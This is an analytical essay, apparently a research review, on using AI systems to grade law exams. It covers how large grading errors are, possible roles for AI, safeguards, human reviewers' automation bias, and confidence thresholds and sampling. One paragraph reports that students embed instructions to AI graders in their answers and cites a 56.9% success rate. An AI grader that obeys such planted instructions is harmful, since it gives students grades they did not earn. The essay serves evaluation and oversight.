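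Whether a constant error in AI grades matters depends on how the school uses the grades. Many US professors grade on a curve, which assigns final grades by rank, and a constant error does not change the ranking. Under a fixed pass mark, as in German state exams, the same error can decide who enters the profession. A professor checking an AI system should therefore measure the average difference between its grades and their own, and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

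Even without a constant error, individual grades can be wrong at a correlation of .93. The typical remaining difference is √(1 − .93²), or about 37%, of the standard deviation of the grades. The standard deviation in the German public-law mock exam was about 4 points, so the typical difference would be about 1.5 points. At .78, the lowest correlation with a rubric, it would be about 2.5 points. Errors of this size matter most for students near the pass mark.

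Claims that AI outperforms human graders have a related weakness. In *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) had an AI system and human experts regrade 1,600 short answers from 16 university courses, none of which they had graded before. The paper does not identify any of the exams as law exams, and the system is now old. The system's median error was 44% smaller than the humans', but the researchers counted any departure from the original official grade as an error. The system was trained on other grades from the same university, where the researchers worked. It may therefore have predicted that university's grading habits better than the human experts did, without assessing the answers better.

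### Four roles for AI in grading

How much authority a professor keeps depends partly on when they see the AI's grade.

| Role of the AI | When the professor sees its grade | What the professor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden check on graders | Only if a grader's results look unusual overall | Every grade |
| Second reader | After recording their own grade | Every grade, and whether a disagreement justifies a change |
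| Drafter | Before deciding | Whether to accept, change or reject each proposal |
| Sole grader | Possibly only on appeal | The exam, the rubric, the pass mark and any appeals |

Testing organisations already check for unusually strict or lenient examiners by hiding scripts with known scores in their piles, and an AI system could extend the comparison to every script. Suppose four examiners each grade a random share of 400 scripts. Three average 1 point below the AI's grades, and the fourth averages 3 points below. The AI may be lenient by a point, but that would affect all four equally, so the extra 2 points are a reason to review the fourth examiner's grading. The faculty should not just add 2 points to those scripts. German law, for instance, lets each examiner set their own standard, and only someone who reads the scripts can tell a strict standard from a mistaken one.

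In the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Schwarcz advises professors to use AI as a second reader. They would grade by themselves first, then double-check any exam where the AI's grade differs. This keeps the AI from influencing the first grade, and the discrepancies that Cope and colleagues reviewed show that it can reveal a professor's mistakes. But it takes more time than ordinary grading and misses any mistake that both the professor and the AI make. If the AI consistently grades 3 points higher, a school that flags every 3-point difference would flag the whole class, so it has to measure and subtract that difference first. Nagl considers using AI as a second reader plausible but barely tested, and argues that exam regulations should provide for it because it can affect the result.

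As a drafter, the AI proposes a grade and reasons before the professor has decided. Of the roles in which a professor still approves each grade, this one could save the most time, but the professor may anchor on the proposed grade. Nagl wants the examiner to read every script and form a view before looking at the proposal. If the examiner records that view as a grade, the AI in practice becomes a second reader, and most of the time saved on reading is lost. The remaining savings come from help with writing reasons and adding up points.

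When AI is the sole grader, its grades take effect without a professor reviewing each script. Nagl found no study that validates this for exams that count towards a degree. It also faces legal obstacles in Europe. Some US law schools have long-standing rules that professors must grade exams personally, as Cope and colleagues acknowledge in a passage quoted by Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors*. It is unclear whether AI grading would comply with these rules.

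The case for grading without a professor's review is much stronger for practice exams than for finals. In the ABA Journal's *Generative AI is now capable of grading law school exams* (2026), Schwarcz says his earlier research found that students who received individual feedback did better in that course and their others. Writing such feedback for his first-year class takes him about a week, so most students elsewhere get little of it. A wrong AI grade on a practice exam harms a student less than one on a final, and the student can ask the professor about it.

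But agreement on total grades does not by itself show that the feedback is good. Two graders can both award 14 points while crediting different arguments, and a student needs to know which argument was missing. Schwarcz next wants to test whether AI scores match a professor's on each part of the rubric. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI feedback improves learning in law, and that generous practice grades can mislead students about how prepared they are.

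### Nagl's safeguards

For exams that count, Nagl proposes safeguards for an AI grader that applies a rubric. First, the examiner writes the rubric, or reviews and adopts one that a model has drafted, and finalizes it before grading begins. Each criterion is a small yes-or-no question about an argument the candidate should make, because graders agree better on such questions than on finer scales. The examiner decides how many points each criterion earns and how the total converts into a grade. Ordinary code adds the points, since language models sometimes add incorrectly.

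The rubric also has a version number. If the examiner finds halfway through grading that a criterion is unfair, they issue a new version and have all the scripts graded under the old one regraded, so that every student faces the same standard. Writing a rubric in this detail takes a lot of time. In a Chinese benchmark of practical legal tasks that Nagl cites, experts took about three hours to build each task, including its rubric.

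Next, the AI must quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the script. This catches invented quotations but little else. A candidate may state a rule only to reject it, so a genuine quotation can still be misleading, and the examiner has to judge whether the passage deserves the points. If a quotation fails the check, Nagl treats it as a grading system error, and the candidate loses no points for it.

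Before the system grades real scripts, the examiner should test it on answers whose results are already known. An empty answer, an answer on another topic and a copy of the case facts should all score close to zero, while the reference solution should score highly. The examiner should then test altered versions of a real answer. Padding or an invented authority should not raise the grade, and removing a decisive reason should lower it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses a smaller set of such tests. Alongside the AI-written essays for each case, its AI graders receive the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that repeats the facts. Tests like these can reveal a bad grader, but a system that passes may still fail on something the examiner did not think to test.

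Language models can grade the same script differently from one run to the next, so Nagl also asks the school to grade a sample of scripts several times, under each version of the rubric and with two different models. The school then compares the variation caused by reruns, rubric versions and models with the real variation between scripts. Consistency between runs is necessary, but it is little evidence that the grades are correct, because the AI can fail to credit a defensible argument on every run if the rubric omits it.

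A school can calibrate an AI grader by comparing its grades with those of people who graded the same sample without seeing the AI's grades or each other's. The school can then check whether the AI differs from the human graders more than they differ among themselves. In *BenGER*, Nagl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's grades for human-written solutions correlated at .76 with the average of three blind reviewers. On the same solutions, two models from different companies passed a statistical test of whether an AI grader could stand in for a single reviewer.

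A school has to repeat the calibration whenever the model changes. Nagl cites research in which model updates shifted the severity of AI graders by up to 133 points out of 1,000, or about 2.4 points on an 18-point scale. A newer model may also respond differently to the same rubric. On the German exams, adding the sample solution and rubric raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders but lowered GPT-5.1's.

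Calibration can also take authority away from the examiner. Software can adjust the points for each criterion until the totals match a sample of human grades as closely as possible. This may improve agreement, but it also changes what the exam rewards. Nagl treats such an adjustment as a grading decision that the examiner must review and adopt.

The last safeguard, after escalating doubtful scripts to the examiner, is a log of the AI's original proposal, the versions of the model and rubric, and every change a person made, with the reason. Each change is classed as a correction to how the AI applied a criterion, a change to the rubric, or an individual decision about that script. If people make many corrections on one criterion, the rubric probably needs rewriting. The log also shows when an examiner never changes anything, so the faculty can at least ask why.

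Research or law supports most of these measures individually, but the combination is a proposal that nobody has validated. Nagl acknowledges this and lists the tests it would have to pass, including one of whether examiners correct confident but wrong AI proposals. A companion study on a single German exam is in preparation. Nagl also builds AI graders and says this may bias his reading of the evidence.

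### When a good answer skips a step

Even a careful rubric can fail when a candidate takes a different route through the case. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, and the answer to A decides whether B arises. Suppose A is whether the parties made a contract and B is whether the seller broke it. The reference solution finds that there was a contract and then discusses the breach. A candidate who argues defensibly that there was no contract has no breach to discuss.

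The software can record that B does not apply, but it still needs a total. The table compares two obvious ways of calculating one.

| Candidate | Points for A | Points for B | Score out of 10 | Score if B is left out when it does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a contract, discusses the breach fairly well | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 80% | 80% |
| Defensibly finds no contract, argues it very well | 4 of 4 | Does not apply | 40% | 100% |
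| Defensibly finds no contract, argues it moderately well | 2 of 4 | Does not apply | 20% | 50% |

Dividing by 10 penalises the second candidate for omitting a step that their solution did not need. Under the conversion used in *BenGER*, where a pass requires 50 of 100 raw points, that candidate would fail despite a flawless answer. Dividing by 4 removes this penalty, but the second candidate then scores higher than the first, who earned twice as many points and dealt with an additional issue. The third candidate would also pass with only 2 points.

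Both calculations set a value on a shorter but defensible answer, so neither is a neutral default. Nagl therefore wants the examiner to set a rule that gives each path comparable opportunities to earn points. The examiner might add criteria for the claims that arise when there is no contract, and weight them by difficulty rather than length. B still counts if the exam asks candidates to continue with an auxiliary opinion, which discusses what would follow if their first conclusion were wrong. If the candidate's denial of a contract is indefensible, the German rule on follow-on errors applies to the later steps.

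An examiner can write such rules only for the paths they foresee. Posner warns that detailed rubrics constrain judgment when students give creative or unexpected answers. Some evidence suggests that AI graders also have difficulty with such answers. In *BenGER*, the points on which the AI grader and human reviewers disagreed most included results reached by a different route from the reference solution. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners read the grading rules differently on a point the rules did not settle. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched the majority's reading or came close, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. The study tests the problem only indirectly, because the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer. Nagl found no tests of AI graders on legal answers that take alternative paths.

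The AI may report that it cannot apply a criterion, but it may also mark an original argument as missing and give a low grade that looks ordinary. This risk is the strongest reason for a professor to read every script.

### Known failures

A Polish experiment shows that an AI grader can differ widely from human examiners even when it has the right answer. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a case in 120 minutes. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, in the 2025 exam under the same conditions as human candidates. The official committee failed all three judgments. According to Nagl, it gave them between 8 and 37 points out of 100 because of cardinal errors, which are mistakes serious enough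 to fail an answer on their own.

An AI grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, at least 48 more than the committee did. One possible explanation is that the AI added up points for the many expected elements in the judgments, while the committee asked whether each judgment was usable at all. A rubric could list cardinal errors and cap the grade when one occurs, but nobody tested whether that would have caught these judgments.

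The experiment covers only three texts, all written by AI models that are now outdated. Karp and colleagues also cite evidence that AI graders favour text written by AI, so the gap might be smaller for student scripts. The result still matters for law schools because the AI graded too generously. Students who receive 85 points for a failing answer are unlikely to appeal, so only a professor who read the script would notice the mistake.

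Students can also try to manipulate an AI grader by embedding instructions to it in their answers. In a 2026 study of rubric-based graders that Nagl cites, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. The figure comes from research on automatic grading in general, so the rate against a particular law school's system could be higher or lower, but it is high enough that a school should not rely on a rubric alone for protection. A professor who looks only at the proposed grade and the AI's reasons may miss an attempt that they could have noticed by reading the whole script.

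### Should the professor or the AI grade first?

Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse University, told the ABA Journal that he has ChatGPT grade essays using rubrics he builds with it, along with model answers and samples he has already graded. At first he more or less redid its grading, but now he only spot-checks it. His main argument is that the AI is consistent because it does not get tired, distracted or frustrated. Graves says he is certain that it scores essays more consistently than he does, which matters most when grading on a curve. He can also ask it which ten issues his students struggled with most and change next year's classes accordingly.

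The evidence on human graders supports this argument. Professors grade inconsistently, and a student whose script comes up late at night is worse off for it. If grades are curved, an AI that gives everyone 3 points too many does no harm. Posner makes the broader claim that AI grading will probably be more consistent and therefore fairer, and that grades with less human error would be more legitimate.

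Graves reports no statistically meaningful difference between the AI's scores and his own grades, and one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions over two courses. These figures are hard to assess because they are one professor's informal results, and he may have missed some hallucinations since he doesn't check every interaction. An AI can also make other kinds of error, such as quoting a script accurately but misjudging its argument. Graves could easily test the AI's consistency by having it grade the same 20 scripts several times in separate sessions and comparing the results, though that would not reveal an error it makes every time.

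Schwarcz, who helped to produce the most favourable evidence for AI grading, refuses to let AI grade before he does. He argues that students expect a person to grade their exams and that it is unfair to take that away without their agreement, an objection that applies even if the AI is accurate. He also thinks that professors must disclose their use of AI, as many universities require students to do. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University disagrees and wants law schools to move past rules that prohibit AI or require its disclosure, because AI tools are already part of so much other software.

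Linna's point applies better to a spell-checker than to a system that proposes grades. A student who doesn't know that AI contributed to the grade cannot object to its use or ask the professor to reread the script with that in mind. Disclosure also takes the professor very little effort.

Students' agreement is harder to get because, as Schwarcz notes, they have little power to refuse the person who grades them. A school could let students choose human grading anonymously, but grading on a curve would then rank scripts from two graders against each other. This would lose some of the consistency that Graves values, unless the professor graded everyone first and used the AI only as a check.

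## Do reviewers catch wrong AI grades?

Letting the AI grade first is safe only if the professor would notice a wrong grade. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with law examiners. The closest evidence is an experiment in which 1,339 Greek school teachers regraded student work that carried a deliberately wrong score. The teachers could easily work out the right grade, but on average their new grades kept roughly half of the error or more.

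### The experiment with Greek teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each teacher one exercise in their own subject. It had five answers, a list marking each as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in the harsh scenario, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient scenario, where only one was. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one scenario and one of two labels, which attributed the score to either a human colleague or an AI grading system.

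No AI system produced the scores. The researchers designed the exercises with a group that included three educators, and checked that the errors resembled those ChatGPT-4o made when they asked it to grade. The teachers averaged about 20 years of experience. The median participant finished the survey in just over seven minutes.

After reading the exercise, teachers entered the grade they thought it deserved. The main outcome, which Goulas and colleagues call the grading fairness gap, is the absolute difference between that grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and a teacher who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

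| Wrong score | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh scores, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. This figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The result held when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point and when they left out teachers who overcorrected.

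For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh scores. An analysis of both scenarios together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between them.

Teachers left errors in place whether they thought the grade came from an AI or a colleague, and this matters more than any difference between the two labels. When they thought a colleague had given the harsh score, their final grades were still 1.38 points from the fair grade on average. They corrected lenient errors even less, regardless of who had supposedly made them. Replacing an AI system with a human assistant would therefore not solve the problem for a law school, because a professor can also leave an assistant's mistakes in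 place.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a press release from August 2026, describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh score with an AI label. But the gap is an average distance, which doesn't show how many teachers made a correction. The average would have been 1.5 if half of them had left the 5 in place and half had changed it to 8, or if every teacher had settled on 6.5. The first pattern would suggest automation bias and the second anchoring, and they need different remedies. A school can check its log for reviewers who never change anything, but reviewers who always move partway to the right grade will look diligent there.

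### What the teachers thought of the AI grader

The teachers did not generally trust AI to grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average ratings were −1.03 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 for how ethically acceptable that would be. They also rated the supposed AI grader less favourably than the supposed colleague. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, Megalokonomou concludes that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant. A faculty therefore can't assume that sceptical professors will be careful reviewers.

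Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. After entering their grade, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility (how accountable it seemed for its decisions), fairness, intentions and understanding. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect these perceptions explained. In the harsh scenario, they attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The two ratings overlap, so these shares can't be added.

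The ratings do not fit this explanation well. If teachers deferred more to the AI because they thought it was more competent, they should have rated its ability above the human colleague's. They rated it lower in both scenarios, although the gap was smaller for harsh scores. Teachers also rated the grader after deciding whether to change the grade, so those who had left a low grade in place might have rated the grader highly to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The finding that teachers deferred more to harsh AI scores comes from random assignment and does not depend on this explanation.

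The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among older teachers, science teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree, the estimated effects were small and not statistically significant. This pattern is worrying for law schools because many law professors have a postgraduate degree and grade essays. But some groups' confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment is weak evidence about which professors would review best.

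### How far the result applies to law exams

Goulas and colleagues made the error easy to find to isolate the effect of the label. They argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to notice subtle ones. That is plausible for a law exam, where the professor has no list of correct answers and a wrong grade may result from one misread argument.

Professors might do better than these teachers, who reviewed a single invented exercise. No student depended on the result, and completing the survey earned a charity €0.50. A professor who has to defend a grade to a real student has more reason to be careful. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make reviewers either rely more on AI or think harder for themselves. A label experiment can't show which effect is stronger. It also leaves out what reviewers learn about a tool over a term and the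 written reasons that a language model usually gives with a grade.

Every teacher saw a score, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have graded without one. Some might have given the lenient exercise more than 2 anyway, for example to reward effort. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how teachers normally grade.

The public registration also differs from the final experiment. In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and proposed to measure how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark. The change of outcome matters little, because for any grade between 5 and 8 in the harsh scenario, the distances from the first mark and from the fair grade add up to 3. But the registration does not mention separate harsh and lenient scenarios, and the main finding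 depends on that split. Another team should repeat the comparison before a law school relies on it.

Teachers who use AI grading in real classrooms do catch some errors. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 US school teachers who used the grading platform Colleague AI in their own classes, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. One teacher noticed that the AI had scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment. Others found that it deducted points for things outside the rubric. Students in one English teacher's class also asked whether their grades were accurate, because the comments were so positive and the scores so low.

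No one independently checked the grades in the pilot, so it can't show how many errors the teachers and students missed. The examples also involve obvious contradictions or complaints about low scores, and none involves a grade that was too generous without being obviously wrong.

### What happened when reviewers had 82 answers to check

The Greek teachers had only one exercise to consider, while reviewers in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran had to decide how to divide 20 minutes among 82 answers. The 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, had all graded in their field but had hardly used AI for it. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the AI's points.

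Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. One complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything". Several groups felt unsupported or thought the AI had created extra work. They later considered checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full points, or those from students whom the AI had placed just below the pass mark. The next section discusses whether a reviewer can safely leave the rest unread.

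Participants also differed over which errors they wanted to find. One looked for points the AI had awarded wrongly, which seemed efficient, but felt guilty about taking them away. Another preferred to look for students the AI had failed unfairly, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". If many reviewers feel this way, they will correct harsh grades more readily than lenient ones, as the Greek teachers did under both labels. However, extra points for one student can push another down the ranking when grades are curved, and can let an unqualified candidate pass a professional exam.

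In the second session, the groups designed paper versions of the interface they would have liked. Their requests fall into four broad types:

- **Finding the cases that matter:** filters and groupings for borderline, extreme or unusual answers, and for answers on which the AI was least certain
- **Understanding the AI:** confidence scores, accuracy figures, explanations, its general grading policy, and highlights on the passages that decided the points
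- **Managing the work:** progress bars, reminders to take a break or finish, and a way to separate finding errors from fixing them
- **Contact with others:** comments for students, a board for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors, and an AI that behaved like a colleague

Two groups of participants left out a button to accept or reject each answer because it made them want to grade everything again. Leaving it out makes sense if the reviewer's job is to monitor the system, but it makes less sense for a German law examiner, who has a legal duty to regrade every answer, which the participants called inefficient.

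The workshops produced ideas for features but did not measure whether any of them helps people catch errors. Some features could make reviewers worse at catching them. Highlights direct the professor to passages the AI marked as important, but the mistake may lie in a passage it did not take into account. Confidence scores are little help when the AI assigns high confidence to a wrong grade. Faas and colleagues also warn that a human-like AI could increase bias, although some participants wanted to talk to one.

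### Why a second grader should not see the first grade

Universities had a similar problem long before AI, when a second examiner could see the first examiner's grade. Nagl cites research showing that examiners are drawn towards a grade they have already seen, and that second examiners agree more with the first when they know the first grade. High agreement between two examiners is therefore weak evidence that the grade is right unless they worked independently.

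Anchoring can also stop a second grade from catching an error in the first. Suppose a faculty asks a third examiner to read any script on which two grades differ by 3 points or more. The first examiner gives 14, and the second would have given 10. If the second sees the 14 and moves halfway towards it, the recorded grades are 14 and 12. They differ by only 2 points, so the third examiner never receives the script, and the average is 13 instead of 12. The same can happen when the first grade comes from an AI system.

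In the Greek experiment, any movement towards the suggested score was an error, because the list of correct answers made that score worthless. On a law essay, a professor who reconsiders after seeing another grade may well improve their own, because individual professors are unreliable graders and a colleague's view, or a well-tested AI's, contains useful information. But once the professor has seen the other grade, nobody can tell how far it influenced them.

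The usual answer is to make the AI a second reader by having the professor record a grade before seeing the AI's. Nagl presents forming a view first as good method, not a legal duty. Recording the grade is safer than only having one in mind, because the professor can't then adjust it unnoticed. The software would have to hide the AI's grade, reasons and highlights until the professor's grade is recorded. It would also have to keep that first grade in the log, even if the professor later changes it, so that it can be compared with the AI's.

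A professor who has already recorded a grade may defend it and dismiss the AI's disagreement, even when the AI has found a real mistake. Recording a grade first therefore protects the independence of the first judgment but doesn't guarantee a better final one. The Greek experiment didn't test this arrangement, because all the teachers saw the score before they graded.

The main cost is time. The studies discussed here do not measure it in law grading, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let *c* be the minutes needed to compare the two grades on a script, *q* the share of scripts that the professor has to reconsider, and *r* the minutes each of those takes. Compared with grading alone, the extra time per script is

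*c* + *qr*

If each comparison takes 1 minute and the professor spends 10 more minutes on 15% of the scripts, the extra time averages 2.5 minutes per script. For 200 scripts that take 15 minutes each to grade, the total rises from 50 hours to a little over 58. Useful comments drafted by the AI would offset some of the extra time, or all of it if they save 2.5 minutes per script.

Approving the AI's proposals at 5 minutes each would take less than 17 hours. Most of the time saved comes from spending a third as long on each script, which is too little to read it as carefully as before. The choice therefore depends partly on how much reading a faculty is willing to give up.

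### Trials without results and the missing test in law

Two later trials could fill some of the gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit 1,500 school teachers. For each piece of work, a teacher sees no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or the same grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. The researchers make some of the AI grades wrong, so they can measure how often teachers reject bad advice (the catch rate) and good advice (the wrong-override rate). The group without AI grades provides the comparison that the first experiment lacked.

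*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers mark a real handwritten script under randomly chosen student names. A third work without AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and a third can use a specially trained assistant that gives either fair or harsh guidance. The trial would show whether AI help shrinks or enlarges differences in how teachers treat the same work under different names. The question matters in law too, because grades in the German state exams differ by candidates' gender and the origin of their names, according to research cited by Nagl.

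The two trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither appears to have published results as of October 2026. In its August release, Monash Business School still listed AI's effect on teachers' biases as future work and said the researchers were developing a training programme on AI oversight. Megalokonomou argues in the release that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to practise recognising when their own judgment is likely to fail. It is also unknown whether such training helps.

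According to Nagl's October 2026 review, no one has tested whether law examiners correct AI proposals that are confident but wrong. A law faculty could test this on old scripts whose grades are final, so that no student would be at risk. It would be difficult to decide which proposals count as wrong, because an essay has a range of reasonable grades. The faculty could have several examiners grade each script blind, then plant AI proposals that fall well outside the range of their grades or credit an argument the candidate never made.

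The test would need about 92 wrong proposals to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and more if each examiner reviews several of them. If the AI were wrong on 10% of scripts, the faculty would need more than 900 scripts to get that many natural errors. Planting errors makes the test manageable, though too many would make the examiners more watchful. The faculty should also include correct proposals, to see how often examiners change them to wrong grades. It should assign some examiners at random to record their own grade before seeing the AI's, to see whether the extra hours lead to more corrections.

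## Can a reviewer safely check only some of the outputs?

A professor who grades 200 scripts alone and then compares every grade with the AI's saves no time. Reading only some of the scripts saves time, but the others go out with grades that no person has checked.

Whether a reviewer can safely skip some outputs depends on how the reviewer chooses which ones to read. The system can send doubtful outputs to the reviewer, or the reviewer can draw a random sample. An institution can also plant outputs with known errors among the real ones to test whether reviewers notice the errors.

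### Sending doubtful grades to a person

In escalation by confidence, the system scores each output for how likely it is to be right. Outputs that score above a threshold take effect, and the rest go to a person. Some systems abstain below the threshold, meaning they propose nothing. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves people with more work.

The score can't come from comparing the grade with the right one, because nobody has graded the script yet. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, derived it from the results of the whole class. They had GPT-5 grade the handwritten answers in 342 first-year exams at ETH Zurich, using the same rubric as the teaching assistants. A statistical model then used the AI's scores to estimate how able each student was and how hard each item was. From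 these it calculated the score *x* to expect from a given student on a given item:

*x* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. If the AI's score is *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk of accepting it is the distance between *s* and the expected score *x*. Suppose the model expects a student to score .9 on an item. If the AI gives full credit, the risk is .1 and the score can stand. If it gives no credit, the risk is .9 and a person reviews the score. A second threshold can be added so that a person also reviews every item on which the AI gave little or no credit.

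| Setting | Items accepted without a person | Agreement with the assistants (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | .85 |
| Risk of at most .3 | 81% | .89 |
| Risk of at most .2, and at least some credit | About 30% | .95 |

Kortemeyer and colleagues describe the accuracy under strict settings as human-level, but they treated every assistant's grade as correct and did not report how closely two assistants would have agreed. Even if the accuracy was human-level, people still had to grade about 70% of the items.

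Checking only some outputs would probably save less work on a law exam than on the calculus exam. An assistant can often grade one step of a calculus problem separately, but a professor can't judge a candidate's argument about breach without reading what the candidate wrote about the contract. If each of the calculus exam's 18 rubric items had an independent 81% chance of acceptance, only about 2% of scripts would need no human grading. The true share would be higher because doubtful items tend to cluster in the same scripts, but a law professor might still have to open most of the scripts.

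### Why confidently wrong grades get through

A threshold catches only the errors that look doubtful. In one calculus script, a strong student made a sign error, then completed the next step correctly using the wrong result. The assistant gave credit for the second step and the AI gave none. The filter flagged the AI's grade because that student was unlikely to fail the step. A weaker student who made the same mistake might have received the same wrong grade without a flag, because the model would have predicted failure. The model's predictions are also based on the AI's own scores, so an error that the AI repeats on every script may not be flagged.

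Having a person review every item that received no credit would protect the weaker student, but it would not catch undeserved credit, which is least surprising when it goes to a strong student.

Commercial tools already let instructors skip reviewing some grades based on the AI's confidence. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their own company's product in *Pensieve Grader*. It labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence, and instructors choose, for each level, whether to see the AI's grade and whether a person must confirm it. For exams, the company suggests trusting only the high-confidence grades and reviewing the rest. In computer science, mathematics, physics and chemistry courses, the high-confidence grades were right 95.4% of the time. At that rate, an instructor who accepts 1,000 of them without review would miss about 46 errors.

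The company also claims that the tool cuts grading time by an average of 65%. This is an estimate, and its formula counts the full grading time for every correct high-confidence grade as time saved. That assumes instructors can check only the high-confidence grades that are wrong, but they can't tell which ones are wrong without checking them all. Instructors who want to catch the remaining errors will therefore save less time.

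An institution can set the threshold more rigorously with a method Nagl cites, which holds agreement with human graders at a chosen level, provided the new scripts resemble those used to set the threshold. Nagl points out that this guarantee applies on average, not to each candidate. Suppose that 95% of 400 accepted grades are right, and that 10 of the 20 errors are among 380 conventional answers and the other 10 are among 20 unusual ones. A 95% guarantee would be met, but a candidate with an unusual answer would have a one in two chance of a wrong grade.

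### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

Nagl therefore wants some scripts to go to the examiner regardless of the AI's confidence, including those with a grade near the pass mark, a contradiction within the answer, a criterion the AI could not apply, or a quotation that does not appear in the script.

A reviewer who reads only borderline scripts needs a wide band to catch most wrong passes and fails. Even at the best correlation that Cope and colleagues found, AI grades would typically be off by about 1.5 points on the German scale. If the differences follow a bell curve, a band of 3 points on either side of the pass mark would catch nearly all of these errors. With a pass mark of 4, the reviewer would have to read every script with a proposed grade between 1 and 7, which could be a large part of the class.

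Unforeseen solutions are harder to detect because the AI can mistake them for missing arguments. Nagl's list also includes criteria on which the AI gave no credit, and checking these is a useful substitute for detecting unforeseen solutions directly. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which tested the much older GPT-4-32k, similarly recommends that people check very low scores whatever the confidence threshold. But a detailed law rubric may have dozens of criteria, and even good scripts will miss some of them, so a school could limit these checks to the criteria that carry the most points.

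Some errors arise before the AI starts grading. Several ETH students wrote on the wrong pages or attached loose sheets, and the system graded each problem without that work. A high confidence score does not rule out this kind of error, because a missing page looks the same as a missing answer. A mismatch between the number of pages handed in and the number scanned would be a better trigger for human review.

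In Germany, none of these triggers can excuse an examiner from reading a script that counts. They can only show where to read twice.

### How large a random sample has to be

Random sampling does not depend on the AI's view of its own work. Let *p* be the share of unread grades that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen grade is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

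1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of the grades are wrong, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of containing an error. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 149, the smallest *n* for which .98^*n* is at most .05. The reviewer must also recognise the error. If the error rate is *p* and the reviewer recognises a fraction *d* of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

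| Share of grades that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including an error | Sample if the reviewer notices 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |

The formula assumes a large number of scripts. In a class of 200 with 4 wrong grades, checking 105 scripts is enough, but that is still more than half the class. Sampling saves far more time when a university has 10,000 grades to check, because the required sample barely grows with the number of grades.

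If a sample of 149 grades contains no errors, the university can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of all the grades are wrong. Among 10,000 grades, that could still mean nearly 200 errors. If the sample contains an error, there are probably others, but the university won't know where. Sampling therefore tests the grading process, and a student outside the sample benefits only if the university acts on a bad result.

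### How lawyers validate document review

Litigation lawyers have relied on samples like these for more than a decade. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that answer the other side's requests. A company may hold millions of documents, so lawyers use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software helps sort them. Decover's *Generative AI*, a vendor's blog post, describes *Da Silva Moore* (2012) as the first case in which a US judge endorsed the method.

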